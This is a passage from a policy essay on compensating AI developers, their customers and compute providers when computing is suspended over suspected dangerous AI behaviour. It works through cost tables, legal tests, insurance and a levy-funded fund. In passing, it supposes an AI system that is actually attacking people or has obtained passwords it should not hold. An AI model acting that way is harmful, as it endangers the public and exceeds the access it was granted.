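The developer bears the loss if its contract still requires it to pay rent for the three-day suspension, and the provider bears it if the contract requires the rent to be waived. A compensation law should pay for this loss only once, to whichever company bore it.

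Rent is often the smaller part of the damage. If the developer uses half the chips to train a new model and half to serve an existing one, an abrupt halt wastes an average of 1.5 hours of training, as in the earlier checkpoint example. Restarting and checking the run might take another six hours. Those 7.5 hours on 8,000 chips cost $150,000. If the developer also loses $4 million in profit from its existing model, after paying the rent, and the businesses using that model lose $20 million, the total including rent is $27.03 million.

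| What the law covers | Developer receives | Its customers receive | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent only | $2.88m | $0 | $24.15m |
| Rent and lost training work | $3.03m | $0 | $24.00m |
| All the developer's losses | $7.03m | $0 | $20.00m |
| The same, after a $500,000 deductible | $6.53m | $0 | $20.50m |
| The same, with the deductible and a $5m cap | $5.00m | $0 | $22.03m |
| Everyone's losses | $7.03m | $20.00m | $0 |
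| Everyone's losses, sharing a $10m cap in proportion | $2.60m | $7.40m | $17.03m |

The biggest decision is whether to compensate the developer's customers. Courts and legislatures often exclude such downstream losses because they are hard to prove and have no natural limit. A hospital might claim for postponed operations, and its suppliers might then claim for canceled orders. A legislature could reasonably exclude most of these claims but make an exception for users on the agency's advance list of critical services, whom an interruption would harm most.

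If the law also compensated the customers but kept the cap at $10 million, the developer would get $2.60 million, less than if the law compensated it only for its rent.

A deductible saves the cost of processing small claims. It could also be a waiting period. If compensation began only after 12 hours, this developer would bear up to $480,000 in rent. A six-hour suspension would cost the public nothing and the developer $240,000 in rent, which a company of that size should be able to absorb.

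These rules would work badly for small companies, which are probably the most likely to face an unnecessary suspension. A startup that spends $2,000 a month on computing loses only about $200 of rent in a three-day suspension, but it might lose its biggest customer. Refunding the rent would barely help, and a $500,000 deductible would exclude the startup from compensation. The deductible should be a share of what the customer normally spends, and a small company should be able to claim some lost profit. A minimum payment of, say, $5,000 would be simpler than asking a five-person company to prove its losses.

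### What officials knew and what proved true

A compensation law can judge a suspension by the evidence officials had when it began or by whether the danger proved real.

| Case | Paid if the test is what officials knew? | Paid if the test is what proved true? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of an attack, and the attack was real | No | No |
| Strong evidence, but the traffic came from an authorized security test | No | Yes |
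| Weak evidence, and there was no danger | Yes | Yes |
| Weak evidence, but the system was in fact attacking people | Yes | No |

The first test is easier on officials, who can't know the future. But it leaves innocent customers with the cost of every reasonable mistake, and judges tend to defer to officials who acted in an emergency. Pena lost because the police had behaved reasonably, even though nobody suspected him of anything. The test can also produce an odd result in the last case, where a developer whose system really was attacking people would be paid because the official had acted on a hunch.

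The second test is fairer to customers but more expensive. In the earlier example of two independent checks, an alarm that passed both was 47% likely to be real. An agency that acted on 100 such alarms would be wrong about 53 times. At $2.88 million per mistake, it would owe about $153 million, even if every decision had been sensible. It would owe nothing under the first test if courts accepted the evidence.

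That cost is small compared with the benefits. If each of the other 47 suspensions prevented $200 million of harm, together they would prevent $9.4 billion. But the agency would pay the compensation, while other people would avoid the harm. An agency with $50 million a year for compensation would expect to run out after about 33 suspensions. Its officials might then start waiting for more proof, although waiting would be bad for the public.

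In a footnote to *Caltex*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated a story that the Lord Mayor of London refused to have forty wooden houses pulled down during the Great Fire of 1666 because he feared being liable for trespass, and half the city burned. The Lord Mayor feared personal liability, but an official who is immune from personal lawsuits, and whose agency doesn't pay the compensation, has much less reason to hesitate.

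The law could therefore use a different test for each party. The government would pay customers from its general funds if the suspension proved mistaken. The provider's immunity and the official's performance would be judged by what each knew at the time. If a review found that an official had acted on evidence no sensible person would accept, part of the payment could come from the agency's own budget. This would keep some pressure on agencies to investigate without punishing reasonable mistakes.

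Establishing what was true can be difficult, because a successful suspension prevents the harm that would have proved it necessary. A developer could always say that its system would have stopped by itself. The food-law test partly solves this because it depends on whether a risk existed at the time, rather than on whether harm would have followed. Investigators can often determine that from logs, for example by checking whether the system had obtained passwords it shouldn't have. If the records are unclear, the agency should have to prove the risk, since it chose to act and usually has more of the evidence. This rule shouldn't apply if the developer deleted or failed to keep its own logs.

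### Insurance and an industry fund

Companies might buy insurance instead, but standard policies are poorly suited to these losses. Reason's *Police Destroyed Innocent People's Property* (2026) noted that most policies exclude damage that the government causes, and Pena's insurer refused to pay. Ordinary business-interruption insurance also usually requires physical damage, which suspending a server does not cause.

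Insurers could sell policies that cover losses from suspensions. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of a mistaken suspension that costs it $7.03 million, its expected loss is about $70,000 a year, and the premium would be somewhat higher. An insurer might offer a discount to developers that keep good logs and answer the phone at night, since these practices would also help prevent mistakes.

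One suspension order can affect thousands of businesses at once. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users worldwide lost access to it for more than two weeks. An insurer that covered many of them would have faced all their claims together. Nobody yet has enough data on such orders to price this insurance reliably.

An industry fund could spread the losses more widely, but the cedar dispute shows how one can go wrong. According to Fischel, Virginia's original 1914 law promised to compensate cedar owners from a special tax on apple trees. Landowners claimed compensation even though most of the cedars were worth more cut than standing, and the fund was at risk of running out. The apple growers then resisted claims for lost property value, and Virginia's courts sided with them by reading the law narrowly. Courts in West Virginia allowed such claims but awarded very little. Fischel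 argued that working out the payments would have cost far more than the payments themselves.

An AI company could abuse a compensation fund in a similar way. A developer with idle chips or a failing product might welcome a three-day suspension if the fund paid for it. Because providers meter their customers' use, the fund could base payments on what the customer was running in the week before the suspension. Paying a fixed amount per chip-hour would avoid most disputes about value.

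Virginia taxed apple growers because cutting the cedars helped them. Stopping a dangerous AI system would benefit too many people for that approach, so a levy on computing would instead make the industry that creates the risk pay for it. If customers spend $50 billion a year on rented AI computing, a 0.1% levy would raise $50 million a year, enough for seven claims of $7.03 million each. Covering everyone's losses in the three-day example would use more than half of that. The fund would therefore need to cap its payments for each incident or have a government guarantee for the largest ones. The levy could exempt small customers, who contribute little to the risk.

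A fund would be most useful when a provider suspends a customer without a government order. In that case no official has made a decision, so the Fifth Amendment doesn't apply and the government has less reason to pay. Requiring the provider to refund the rent would undo much of its immunity. In the earlier model, a provider with immunity alone would suspend a customer once an alarm was 33% likely to be real. If it also had to refund $2.88 million, it would wait until the probability reached 77%.

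The fund could pay the refund instead if the provider had met the conditions for immunity and reported the suspension on time. The provider could contribute a small fixed amount, such as $100,000, so that it would still have a reason to call the customer first. This contribution would raise the provider's threshold only from 33% to about 38%.
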